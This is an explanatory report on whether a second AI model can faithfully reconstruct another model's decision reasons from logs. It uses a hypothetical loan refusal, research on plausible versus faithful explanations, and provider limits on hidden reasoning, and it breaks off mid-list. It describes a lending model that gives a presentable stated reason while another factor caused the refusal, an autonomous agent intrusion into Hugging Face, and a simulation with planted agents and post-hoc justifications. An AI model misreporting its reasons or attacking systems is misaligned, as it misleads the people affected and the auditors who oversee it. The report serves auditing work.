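# Using a second AI model to reconstruct a first model's reasons from stored records

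## A decision, its record and a second model asked to explain it

Reconstructing a model's reasons from stored records means giving a second AI model the records of a first model's decision and asking it why the first model decided as it did. This report also calls the second model the reviewing model, and calls its explanation the reconstruction. Auditors, safety researchers and security teams can all use such explanations. However, a reconstruction can read well and agree with every line of the record but still be wrong about the cause.

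### Models, agents, transcripts and chains of thought

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Training sets the weights, the numbers that govern this computation, and ordinary use does not change them. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper written largely at the UK AI Security Institute, accordingly uses "AI model" for the static set of weights alone. A model therefore has no memory of a decision it made last spring unless someone saved the text and feeds it back in. Because the software often picks the next token partly by chance, the same input can lead to a different answer on another run.

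An agent is a model that works in a loop and uses tools. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe it as a system that pursues goals autonomously, makes decisions one after another and works out how to complete a task. The model writes a request, for instance to look up a credit history. The surrounding software (the scaffold) carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A long task can take hundreds of rounds, and some agents hand parts of the work to other agents. A decision at the end may therefore depend on a search result from the beginning.

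The transcript is the part of the record that shows one run in order: the instructions, the model's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Dubois and colleagues count anything that the use of an AI system generates as a log, so the full record also includes times, token counts, error codes and sometimes scores from an earlier analysis. Someone has to choose to keep these things, usually without knowing which decision anyone will later dispute.

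Many models also write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. The model generates this text token by token, like any other text, and it becomes part of the input from which the model computes the answer. The reasoning can therefore influence the decision, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it does, or that it mentions every other influence. The stated rationale is any reasons for the decision that the model gives in the record, whether in the chain of thought or in a short explanation written alongside or after the answer.

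### Why people hand the record to another model

The most obvious reason to use a second model is the volume of the records. Pilditch and colleagues examine one run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning research paper from a brief. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work that the main agent had delegated to 79 sub-agents. At about three quarters of an English word per token, that is nearly ten million words for one attempt at one task. Transcripts of hundreds of pages are common in such tests, and qualified reviewers don't get more time as transcripts get longer. Dubois and colleagues call reading every transcript impractical for large collections. One alternative they describe is to paste a transcript into a chat window and ask a language model what happened and why the agent failed. They recommend this for building intuition and finding hypotheses,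 but caution that such exploration is not rigorous evidence.

Speed matters most after an attack. In July 2026, an autonomous agent system broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's staff ran language-model agents over the whole log of more than 17,000 recorded events and, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), finished in hours what would usually take days.

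The first model may also be unavailable, because developers retire old versions and customers change suppliers. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model mainly involved, so METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) had to rely on about 1,300 transcripts instead of querying the model. Even if the first model is still available, it has no memory of the run, so it too must read the record and write a fresh account. Experiments are needed to find out whether having the same weights gives it any advantage over an outsider.

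People still have to check a second model's explanation. Pilditch and colleagues warn that a reviewing model adds more text to interpret, that it can overstate its confidence, and that people may find its errors hard to verify. In their view, the worst outcome would be to replace unread transcripts with claims that nobody can confirm.

### The loan file

Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide on loan applications. One applicant earns 31,000 a year, has been in their current job for fourteen months, and lives in a given postcode. The model refuses the loan and writes "short employment history" as its reason. Six months later the applicant complains, and the lender gives the file to a second model and asks why the first model refused the loan.

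The question has at least four meanings:

1. What happened?
2. What reasons did the first model state?
3. What caused the refusal?
4. Was the refusal justified?

Someone has to choose among these meanings of "why" before a reviewing model's answer is much use, because each meaning calls for different evidence. People who ask "why" in conversation rarely have to make this choice.

Finding out what happened means establishing that this version of the model received this application on this date, that it returned a refusal, and that no employee changed the outcome afterwards. Log entries are the natural evidence, preferably from more than one system. If the model's own log and the lender's outgoing mail both show a refusal on the same day, the refusal is fairly well established. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, builds a method on this idea and illustrates it with a constructed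 case. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the mail gateway logged the delivery and the agent's chat interface logged a user's confirmation, but the server that issues permissions held no approval. Given that the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the firm's statement. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost, so nobody can tell whether the server had issued an approval.

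The records in Zhao's example show that someone's account confirmed the email, but they do not establish what that person understood or intended. Similarly, Hugging Face used analysis agents to obtain a timeline of the intrusion, a map of the stolen credentials and a way to separate real damage from decoys. A defender urgently needs to know what happened, but this information does not explain why the attacking agents chose one step over another.

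The stated reason, "short employment history", is the easiest of the four to recover, at least here, because anyone can check a second model's answer against the words in the file. A longer record makes this harder. For example, a chain of thought might be mostly about the applicant's income while only the job appears in the final line, and an accurate report would then have to give both and note the mismatch. The task is still to find text and quote it accurately, which doesn't require testing the first model, and no result about that model's inner workings could show that the quotation was wrong.

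The cause of the refusal is harder to determine. The first model might in effect refuse anyone with less than two years in the job, anyone who earns below 35,000, or anyone from this applicant's postcode. Each rule would produce this refusal, and the model could have written the same three words under any of them. One file records one combination of circumstances and one outcome, which is too little to tell the rules apart. A counterfactual test would help. The first model would receive the same application with only the time in the job changed, from fourteen months to forty, to see whether its decision changes. A second run would restore the fourteen months and change the postcode. Decisions on many other applicants would also help, but they would separate the possible causes less clearly, since people who differ in postcode tend to differ in income too. The file that the second model received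 contains none of this evidence.

Lending law already distinguishes the reason a lender gives from the factor that decided the outcome. In the United States, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitle a refused applicant to specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that publishes the official commentary on those rules, states in *Comment for 1002.9* that the reasons disclosed "must relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a lender first applies a scoring system and then has a person review the file, the reasons must come from whichever stage the applicant failed, so a lender whose scoring system turned someone down cannot substitute a more presentable reason that an employee noticed later. Under this standard, a notice giving "short employment history" as the reason would be false if the postcode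 had decided the matter, even though fourteen months may well be short and the notice faithfully copies what the model wrote.

The difference matters to the applicant too. The legislative history of the 1976 amendments to the Act lists a recent change of employment among the reasons that a refused consumer should benefit from knowing (reproduced in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*). An applicant given this reason can stay in the job for another year and apply again, but the year is wasted if the real reason was the postcode.

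Whether the refusal was justified depends on a standard outside the decision, such as the lender's credit policy, discrimination law or the repayment history of similar borrowers. Knowing what caused the refusal doesn't settle whether it was justified. If employment length caused it but the applicant met the policy's twelve-month requirement, the model acted on the reason it gave and still broke the policy. If the postcode caused it but the applicant earned less than the policy's minimum income of 35,000, the policy required the refusal even though the model's ground for it may be unlawful. The CFPB's commentary also separates cause from justification. It requires a lender to disclose the actual reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see how that reason relates to creditworthiness.

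For claims about policy, Zhao advises identifying the policy and its version before anyone opens the records. For the loan file, this means the policy in force on the day of the refusal, which may differ from the one on the lender's website six months later. This step also guards against mistaking a plausible reason for the actual one. A second model that lacks the policy can still explain sensibly why lenders worry about short employment, but an argument for refusing such applicants is not evidence that the first model refused this one for that reason.

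### "Reconstructing the documented rationale" and the claim that logs show why

A lender might describe the second model's job as "reconstructing the documented rationale". The phrase sounds precise, and it covers two different jobs. It can mean collecting the reasons that stand in the record, or it can mean recovering what drove the decision, with the record as evidence. For the loan file the results might be these two sentences:

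- The first model gave short employment history as its reason for refusing.
- The first model refused because of short employment history.

Anyone with the file can confirm the first sentence, but the second is a causal claim that the file alone does not establish. In a report of several pages, it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing, and a manager who reads only the summary cannot tell which task the second model did. Someone making a careful request would therefore specify which of the two sentences they want.

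Much of the writing on the governance of agents does not draw this distinction. In *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, a review of trust, risk and security management for multi-agent systems, Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) recommend that organisations log each decision, action, plan and message between agents, with the time, the agent's role, the context and a rationale. They write that such logs enable auditors to "trace how and why a particular outcome was reached". *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), which offers design patterns for agent software, also recommends an audit trail that covers why the agent decided to act as well as what it did. Its pattern lists the reasoning chain among the things to record, but the sample code for logging an action before it runs fills in only the time, session, function name and phase.

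Other accounts are less ambitious. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, see regulators and standards bodies converging on audit trails good enough to reconstruct a system's chain of decisions and actions for audits and incident response. Read narrowly, that chain is a sequence of steps, which is part of what happened rather than why. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically but, as Zhao observes, does not specify which records would settle a given claim. Zhao examines six claims that operators commonly make about their agents, from "every external action is logged" to "the agent follows policy P", and none of them concerns the agent's own reasons for what it did.

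The claim to be tested is that detailed logs let an auditor trace both how and why an outcome was reached. Tracing how is plausible wherever the logs are complete and somebody can check them against an independent record. Tracing why is more doubtful, because in the scheme that Raza and colleagues propose it relies on the rationale attached to each entry, and a language model agent will usually have written that rationale itself. An auditor who reads it learns the stated reason, which may not be the actual cause. Adding more entries of the same kind cannot show how often the two coincide.

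## The difference between a faithful explanation and a post-hoc rationalisation

A logged rationale can be clear and sensible but wrong about what caused the model's output. The natural language processing (NLP) paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the output. The same explanation may be plausible to a loan officer but not to an applicant, whereas its faithfulness doesn't vary with the reader because it depends on what the model did.

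An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a design in which developers attach a text generator to a model and train the generator on human-written explanations. The generator learns what a human explanation of such a decision looks like, but nothing in this training guarantees that its text matches what the model computed. A second model that reads the file on a refused loan is in a similar position. It has learned from much human writing about lending, and the file contains the application and the refusal but not the computation that led from one to the other.

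A post-hoc rationalisation is a set of reasons that make a decision look sensible but did not produce it. The technical literature uses "post-hoc" differently, for any method of interpreting a model that already exists, as opposed to building a model whose workings people can read directly. Every reconstruction from records is post hoc in this second sense. That is not a defect in itself, since accident investigators also start after the event and often get the cause right.

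Take again the case in which the postcode caused the refusal but the applicant earned less than the policy's minimum income. Four statements about the refusal then come out as follows:

| Statement | What it is | Is it true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gave short employment history as its reason. | A report of the stated rationale | Yes, the words are in the file |
| The model refused because fourteen months is a short time in a job. | A plausible explanation, and a post-hoc rationalisation | No |
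| The model refused because of the postcode. | A faithful explanation | Yes, even if nobody believes it |
| The applicant earned less than the policy requires. | A justification | Yes, but income did not cause the refusal |

Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but false explanation may be the worst kind. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An obviously bad explanation would at least have made the judge suspicious.

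Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because raters who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation. A lender who asks three experienced loan officers to grade a second model's reconstruction will therefore learn only how plausible it is, however carefully they grade. Checking whether an explanation helps people doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly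 treats usefulness to the reader as a third quality, separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful one. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a single decision. For example, "short employment history" is partly true if the lending model refuses only applicants who have both a short time in the job and this particular postcode, but wrong if the model ignores employment.

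### Having a reason and acting because of it

The philosopher Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) deals with the human version of this problem. People often have several reasons for doing something and act on only one. Suppose a human loan officer turns down an applicant. She knows the applicant has been in the job for only fourteen months, and she dislikes the part of town the applicant comes from. Either would make sense of the refusal. If only the dislike moved her, the short employment was a reason she had but not the reason she refused. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson held that explaining an action by reasons must be a form of causal explanation, because nothing else accounts for this difference.

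For Davidson a reason combines a favourable attitude to a kind of action with a belief that the action at hand is of that kind, as the lecture notes *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”* set out. Nobody has to decide whether a language model has attitudes or beliefs in order to use his distinction. It is enough that the application contains several possible grounds for refusal and that the output may have depended on only some of them. (Philosophers in this tradition also speak of "rationalizing" explanations, as the abstract of *Reasons, actions, and the will* does. They mean explanations by reasons, true or false, so their usage is nearly the opposite of the one here.)

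Not every philosopher accepts the argument. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that Davidson's followers can explain why someone acted on one reason rather than another only by adding that it was the stronger motive, and that their opponents can say the same. The dispute matters less for a lending model, because everyone agrees that a computation produced its refusal. The open question is which parts of the application caused the refusal.

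The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes both of the loan officer's reasons from reasons that justify an action. A normative reason is one that a well-informed, impartial observer would take to favour an action, while a motivating reason is one that the person herself took to favour it and that guided her. The policy's minimum income could be a normative reason to refuse the loan even if the officer never looked at the applicant's income.

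Another of Davidson's examples shows that finding the cause of an action may not be enough to identify the reason for it. As the philosopher Brewer retells it, an exhausted climber wants to be rid of her partner's weight on the rope. She realises that letting go would do it, and the thought so unnerves her that her grip loosens and he falls. Her wish and her belief caused the fall, but she did not drop him for that reason.

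Something similar could happen with the loan file. A model might treat any application that gives employment in months rather than years as incomplete, and refuse it. An experimenter who changed "fourteen months" to "six years" would then get an approval, and may conclude that the model objected to a short employment history. The employment entry did cause the refusal, but because of its unit rather than the length of employment. To find this out, the experimenter would also have to try "seventy-two months".

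The cause of an action need not look like a reason for it. The philosopher Sandis mentions a customer drawn into a shop by the smell of fresh bread, although the smell is not the customer's reason for buying a loaf. If someone later asks about the purchase, the customer will probably talk about the bread rather than the smell.

### Actors and observers who give the same explanation

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) examined how well people can report what influenced their judgements. In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

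In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words before a word-association task. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when the experimenters asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled the rate of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Most students could still recall the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

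The result that matters most for second models comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, which the 1977 paper also reports. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters independently varied five things:

- whether the file described her as attractive
- whether it gave her superb academic credentials
- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
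- whether she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the participant expected to meet her.

Participants rated how much they liked her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible they thought she was. They then estimated how much each of the five factors had influenced each rating. The experimenters controlled the factors, so they could work out the real effects by comparing, for example, the ratings of people who had read about the spilled coffee with those of people who had not.

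A separate group of observers never saw the file. They answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none:

| Rating | Participants' reports with observers' predictions | Participants' reports with the real effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
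| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

For intelligence, the observers' predictions correlated 0.98 with the real effects, so people who had made no judgement were at least as accurate as those who had. On the other three ratings, the observers did about as badly as the participants. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on the same beliefs about what usually causes what. People learn from their culture that academic credentials are a sign of intelligence, and the participants did judge intelligence that way. People have no comparable rule for whether expecting to meet someone makes them like her more. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that an accurate report should count as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outside observer's guess.

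Two explainers can therefore agree because they share expectations, in which case their agreement may be very weak evidence about the cause. For the liking ratings, actors and observers agreed at 0.89, while the actors' reports had no positive relation to the truth. Suppose a second model reads the loan file with the stated rationale removed and also answers "short employment history". Both models could easily give this answer without having any information about the cause, because both have learned from large amounts of human writing, in which short employment is a standard ground for refusing a loan and few lenders admit to refusing anyone because of a postcode. The lender may therefore mistake the second answer for independent confirmation. Asking three more models with similar training would add little evidence.

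Shared expectations often lead to the right answer, though. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports when the real influence is easy to notice and is a plausible cause, and when few other plausible causes are present. Many lending decisions probably meet these conditions. A second model that relies on how lenders usually reason may therefore explain most refusals correctly but fail on the unusual ones, which people are most likely to question. Nisbett and Wilson also predict that explanations become more stereotyped as time passes and people forget what was in front of them, and a second model starts with no memory of what the first model had in front of it.

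The study has well-known weaknesses, some of which the paper acknowledges. The researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Position may have been only one of several influences on the choice of stockings, so shoppers who named another were not necessarily mistaken, and some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The correlations in the table also compare averages for only five factors, and averages can hide individuals who knew quite well what had influenced them.

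*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further than earlier critics and argues that sceptics have misread the stocking experiment. It argues that the stockings' position was a cause of the shoppers' decision process, whereas introspection is supposed to reveal the process itself, so failing to report the cause does not show that introspection is untrustworthy. The paper also objects to equating introspection with reasoning or with looking back on a choice. This may well be a sound defence of introspection, but an applicant who asks why a model refused a loan wants to know the cause, which the shoppers got wrong.

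*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several respects, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers inferred each person's actual method from the pattern of their choices and compared it with the report. People's own reports were more accurate than the judgements of informed observers, which was the test Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. Nisbett and Wilson's strongest claim, that people do no better than observers, therefore looks too general. A second model is in the observer's position, so it may start at a disadvantage that fluent writing will not make up for.

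### Two lending models and one file

Suppose two lending models both receive the application from the loan file. The tenure model refuses anyone who has been in their job for less than two years, and the postcode model refuses anyone from this applicant's postcode. Both refuse the applicant and write "short employment history", so their records are identical, but the postcode model writes it because the phrase is common in refusal letters.

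Suppose two lending models each refuse an application and leave identical records, but one refused because of the applicant's short employment history and the other because of the postcode. Another model then reads each record and says what caused the refusal, using only the record and its general knowledge about lending. If it always gives the same answer to the same question about the same text, it must explain both refusals the same way. Any explanation that names one of these causes and excludes the other is therefore wrong about at least one refusal.

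The second model might answer differently on the two occasions because its word choice is partly random, but this can't raise its average accuracy above one half. Let *p* be the probability that it answers "employment" when it reads this file. The file is the same both times, so *p* is too. The second model is therefore right about the tenure model with probability *p* and about the postcode model with probability at most 1 − *p*, which average to at most one half. A more capable second model has the same limit, because the file doesn't contain the missing information.

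The second model would be right more often if it knew how common each kind of model is. If tenure models made nine out of ten such refusals, it could always answer "employment" and be right 90% of the time. But it would be wrong about every applicant refused by a postcode model, and these applicants have the strongest grounds for complaint. It can avoid this error by answering that the file does not show which of the two causes led to the refusal. This is true in both cases, but it leaves the lender's question unanswered.

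When the second model attributes the tenure model's refusal to short employment, its explanation is faithful because it names the actual cause. But it would have given the same explanation if the cause had been the postcode, so one correct explanation is poor evidence that the method can be trusted.

The two lending models agree on some applications but not others. Someone from the same postcode with ten years in the job would get a loan from the tenure model and a refusal from the postcode model, so rerunning them with such an applicant would tell them apart. If they agreed on every possible application, it would be much less clear that they had different reasons. One could then object that two models with the same behaviour must have the same reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much research on faithfulness assumes a version of this idea, that two models make the same predictions if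 and only if they use the same reasoning process.

The thought experiment is an extreme case. In practice, two models that work differently will usually write different chains of thought, especially over a long transcript. Records can also contain evidence about causes. For example, if the application never included the postcode, the second model can rule it out as a direct influence.

However, records can differ without helping anyone find the cause. Suppose the postcode model had written "insufficient time in current role" instead. The two files would then differ, but nobody could tell from the wording which model had relied on the postcode. A difference helps only if it occurs more often with one cause than with the other and the reader knows this.

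Suppose researchers had studied many lending models whose real grounds they knew, and found that the chain of thought mentioned the neighbourhood in 60% of refusals caused by the postcode and 20% of refusals caused by short employment (the figures are invented). A reader who initially thought the two causes equally likely should, after finding such a mention, consider the postcode three times as likely as short employment. If the mention were equally common in both groups, it would not change the odds. In the thought experiment, every word in the file is equally common whichever cause was real. Real records lie somewhere between these two situations, and nobody can tell where without having studied cases in which the cause was known.

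### The case against crediting language models with explanation

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a general argument about what researchers may claim for explanations by large language models (LLMs). Wang is concerned with models that explain human decisions, such as why someone turned down a gamble. Applying the argument to a second model that explains a first model's decision is an extension, and it makes some of the premises stronger and others weaker. The argument runs roughly as follows:

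1. Predicting a decision, producing a rationale for it and explaining it are different achievements, and each needs its own kind of evidence.
2. A system can predict decisions and produce good rationales without explaining anything.
3. The evidence that researchers usually offer for explanation by language models could equally come from a system that only predicts and produces rationales.
4. Researchers should credit a model with the strongest achievement that the evidence supports, and no more.
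5. Therefore researchers should not yet credit language models with explaining decisions.

Wang uses "explanation" to mean an account that people have good grounds to regard as tracking whatever generated, constrained or causally shaped the decision. Someone who thinks of explanation mainly as communication could reject the first premise, because on that view a rationale that helps a person understand or contest a decision is already an explanation. Wang accepts this use of the word but regards it as a weaker claim. The weaker claim is often not enough. For example, if employment was not the cause of the decision, the loan applicant wastes a year by staying in the same job to improve their chances. I therefore think the disagreement comes from different views of what the explanation is for, and the first premise holds for audits and complaints.

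The second premise is the most secure. A system could learn which choices people tend to make from correlations alone, then attach a textbook reason to each one. The postcode model does something similar when it refuses for one reason and records another, as did the students who credited their mothers' detergent.

The third premise is the most exposed, because it is a claim about the current research and one good study could overturn it for a particular kind of decision. Wang considers three sorts of evidence:

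- **Accurate prediction.** Someone who declines a gamble may dislike risk in general, may weigh losses more heavily than gains, or may have noticed only the worst outcome. A model can predict the choice without identifying which of these was at work.
- **Convincing rationales.** These show that a model can write convincing rationales, and readers' approval does not connect the text to the source of the decision.
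- **Reasoning that improves prediction.** Wang regards this as the strongest of the three. In one project, researchers trained a model to write out reasoning about people's risky choices while also predicting them. Even so, the reasoning may help the model to predict without describing what went on in the person.

The third premise is usually easy to defend for a second model that works only from stored records. Wang's list of weaker systems includes one that writes reasons after learning the outcome, which is exactly what the second model does. A lender could give the second model the same application with the refusal changed to an approval. If the model then writes an equally fluent explanation that fourteen months of steady work reassured the lender, the fluency of its explanation for the refusal was not evidence of the cause. The original explanation might still be true, but the lender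 would need other grounds for believing it.

If the first model is still available, researchers can run it again on altered inputs, which they cannot do with a person who remembers the first attempt. They can also build models that follow a known rule and check whether a second model recovers it. A related test, called simulatability, measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's decisions on related inputs. These tests could distinguish a faithful explanation from a rationalisation, but they require evidence that is not in the stored records.

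The fourth premise, Wang's rule about how to give credit, allows credit for proposing a hypothesis worth testing, so nobody has to discard an explanation because it is unproven. This fits well with Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees. Some may still find the rule too strict, since doctors and mechanics act on probable explanations all the time and a lender cannot run experiments on every refusal. But a lender who has to decide what to check next can use an unproven answer such as "Short employment history may have caused the refusal, and the file does not exclude the postcode."

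Wang would count an explanation as more than a hypothesis only if researchers specified what it is about, ruled out the weaker systems that could have produced the same result, used evidence suited to the claim, and limited the conclusion to the cases they tested. In the loan example, the claim might be that this version of the model refused this applicant because they had been in their job for less than two years. The evidence would have to show that the refusal depended on the length of employment and that the model would have approved the applicant if they had been in the job longer. That evidence would not show that the second model can explain lending decisions in general.

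The objection that human explanations face the same difficulty has some force against anyone who trusts a loan officer's stated reasons but dismisses a model's. Wang replies that psychologists treat people's reports as data whose value depends on how they were obtained, rather than simply trusting them. The comparison is also weaker for a second model. A loan officer explaining her own refusal at least took part in the decision, and experiments by Morris and colleagues suggest that this can be an advantage. The second model is more like a colleague who finds the file six months later. The colleague may be right, especially if the officer followed the usual rules, but a lender who needed to know whether the postcode had played a part would look at the officer's decisions on other applications.

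## What stored records keep and what they leave out

The loan file so far contains an application, a refusal and three words of explanation. The lender could have stored much more. The table lists the layers a record can have and what each would add once the applicant complained.

| Layer | What it helps to establish | What nobody can tell without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions and input | What the model had in front of it | Whether the postcode could have played a part at all |
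| Retrieved documents | Which parts of the lending policy or credit report reached the model | Whether the model misjudged the case or worked from an outdated policy |
| Tool calls and results | What the model did and learned before it decided | Whether a mistake began with the model or with a credit bureau's reply |
| Chain of thought, raw or summarised | Which considerations the model wrote down on the way, including any it dropped | Whether the model discussed anything besides the reason it finally gave |
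| Stated rationale | Which reason the model gave | Whether the lender's letter repeats the model's reason or an employee's |
| Model version and sampling settings | Which system decided, and how to repeat the decision fairly | Whether a different answer on a rerun comes from chance or from an update |
| Activations | What the model computed from the text | Whether the model represented the neighbourhood internally without mentioning it |

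The record needs to include the exact text that reached the model, which can differ from the form the applicant filled in. If the lender's software added the address of the nearest branch, for example, the model could have inferred the applicant's area from a file with no postcode in it. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) recommends storing identifiers for the retrieved passages that entered the model's context, not a list of everything it could have searched. A lender who knows only that the model had access to the lending policy can't tell whether the model received the twelve-month requirement.

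A rerun can give a different answer, so it helps to store the sampling settings and the probability that the model gave to each answer. A refusal with a probability of 51% would become an approval in about half of reruns, while one with a probability of 99% would rarely change. If the model reasons before answering, these probabilities are still incomplete, because a different chain of thought might have led to different ones. Customers also can't always get them. In July 2025, Microsoft listed token probabilities as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models on its cloud service, along with temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is.

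Activations come closest to the computation itself. A single run produces so many that storing them all is rarely practical, but anyone with the weights and the exact text can compute them again. The lender can do this with an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, but only the provider can do it with a hosted model, and only if the full text survives.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies, 16 of them on ways to create logs. The logging methods commonly keep inputs, results, times and token counts, but fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions it acted under. According to the survey, this is because software can observe a tool call directly, whereas someone has to arrange for reasons and permissions to be logged. The survey covers published methods, so banks and insurers may well keep more or less than this.

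Some tools fill in missing reasoning afterwards. Watson, for example, reconstructs candidate reasoning from an agent's visible inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues caution that the reconstructed text is inferred and is less direct evidence than the original entries in the record. If a tool saves its guesses alongside those entries without labeling them as guesses, a second model may later quote them as the first model's own words.

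### How much reasoning the providers return

A customer who wants to store a model's chain of thought may never receive it. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text. Customers can ask for a summary, but recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return an empty field by default. The response also carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer sends back unchanged so that the model can continue the conversation. A lender that archived every response in full could therefore hold the first model's reasoning without being able to read it. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not help, because Anthropic warns that several recent models may refuse.

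Anthropic has a different model write the summary, and the model that did the thinking never receives it. A second model that reads the summary months later is therefore interpreting another model's account. Anthropic states that summaries preserve the key ideas, but in a disputed refusal, a passing remark about the neighbourhood could matter more, and the customer can't check whether the summary omitted such a remark.

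OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, in a version written for GPT-5.5, describes a similar arrangement. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning, but it returns a summary only on request, can supply an encrypted copy, and reports how many tokens the model used for reasoning. A record might therefore show that the model used 1,024 reasoning tokens before refusing a request, without including the reasoning itself.

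Empty fields are easy to misread. On Anthropic's service, an empty thinking block means that the model reasoned but the setting hid the text, while a missing block can mean that the model answered without reasoning. Faults can also leave fields empty. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a participant confirmed that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were returning empty summaries to customers who had chosen the "concise" setting.

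Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). AWS's *Extended thinking* tells customers who want the full text from Claude 4 models to contact their account team. Open-weight models still provide the full text, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the raw reasoning of the company's open-weight models. A lender that expects complaints therefore has a reason to choose an open-weight model, or to negotiate for access to the full text, before it makes its first decision. Experiments are needed to test whether even the raw text gives the model's real reasons.

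### Reasons written before, with and after the decision

A model's written reasons can influence its decision only if it writes them first. Reasons requested separately after the decision may still be true, since the same weights may respond to the same features of the application. But the model can then see the decision and only has to explain it, as is always the case for a reviewing model.

For reasons written in the same answer as the decision, the order within the answer matters. If the lender's format asks for the reason and then the verdict, the reason can influence the verdict. If the verdict comes first, the model writes the reason to follow a verdict it has already given, even though the log gives both the same time. (A model that reasoned beforehand may be repeating something from its chain of thought, which a reader can check only if the record includes that text.)

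Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, ran a simulation in which they could count reasons that came after the action. Groups of agents, usually twelve, decided whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts, and the researchers planted some agents that always chose dismissal. Each of the other agents, which the paper calls honest, gave an answer and then a reason of at most one short sentence. The software drew the action at random from the model's probabilities for the two options instead of simply accepting the answer, so an agent whose text argued for escalating an alert could end up dismissing it.

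In the runs where agents could read one another's reasons, the honest agents made 92,874 decisions. For 27.2% of these, the reason contradicted the action that the software had drawn, so the software discarded the reason. The model then wrote a new reason to fit the action for 11.0% of all decisions, and the other 16.2% had no reason. The new reasons, which the appendix calls post hoc justifications, made up about 13% of the explanations that honest agents passed on. The agents who received them could not identify them, because each memory entry recorded the two actions, the partner's role and the partner's reason, but not how the reason was produced.

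These percentages result from the experiment's unusual way of choosing actions, so they don't estimate how often deployed models rationalise. This kind of mismatch doesn't arise when software takes the decision straight from the model's text. The simulation is useful because the researchers knew which reasons were replacements, which a reader of the stored sentences would not have known. A lender can avoid this uncertainty by keeping every version of a reason, with its timestamp and the request that produced it.

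### A separate field for reasons

Vispute and Kadam, who work at Oracle, want agents to record their reasons while they work, in fields made for the purpose. Their Agent Execution Record has three such fields for each step:

- intent, or why the agent chose the action
- observation, or what it concluded from the result
- inference, or how that conclusion changes its plan.

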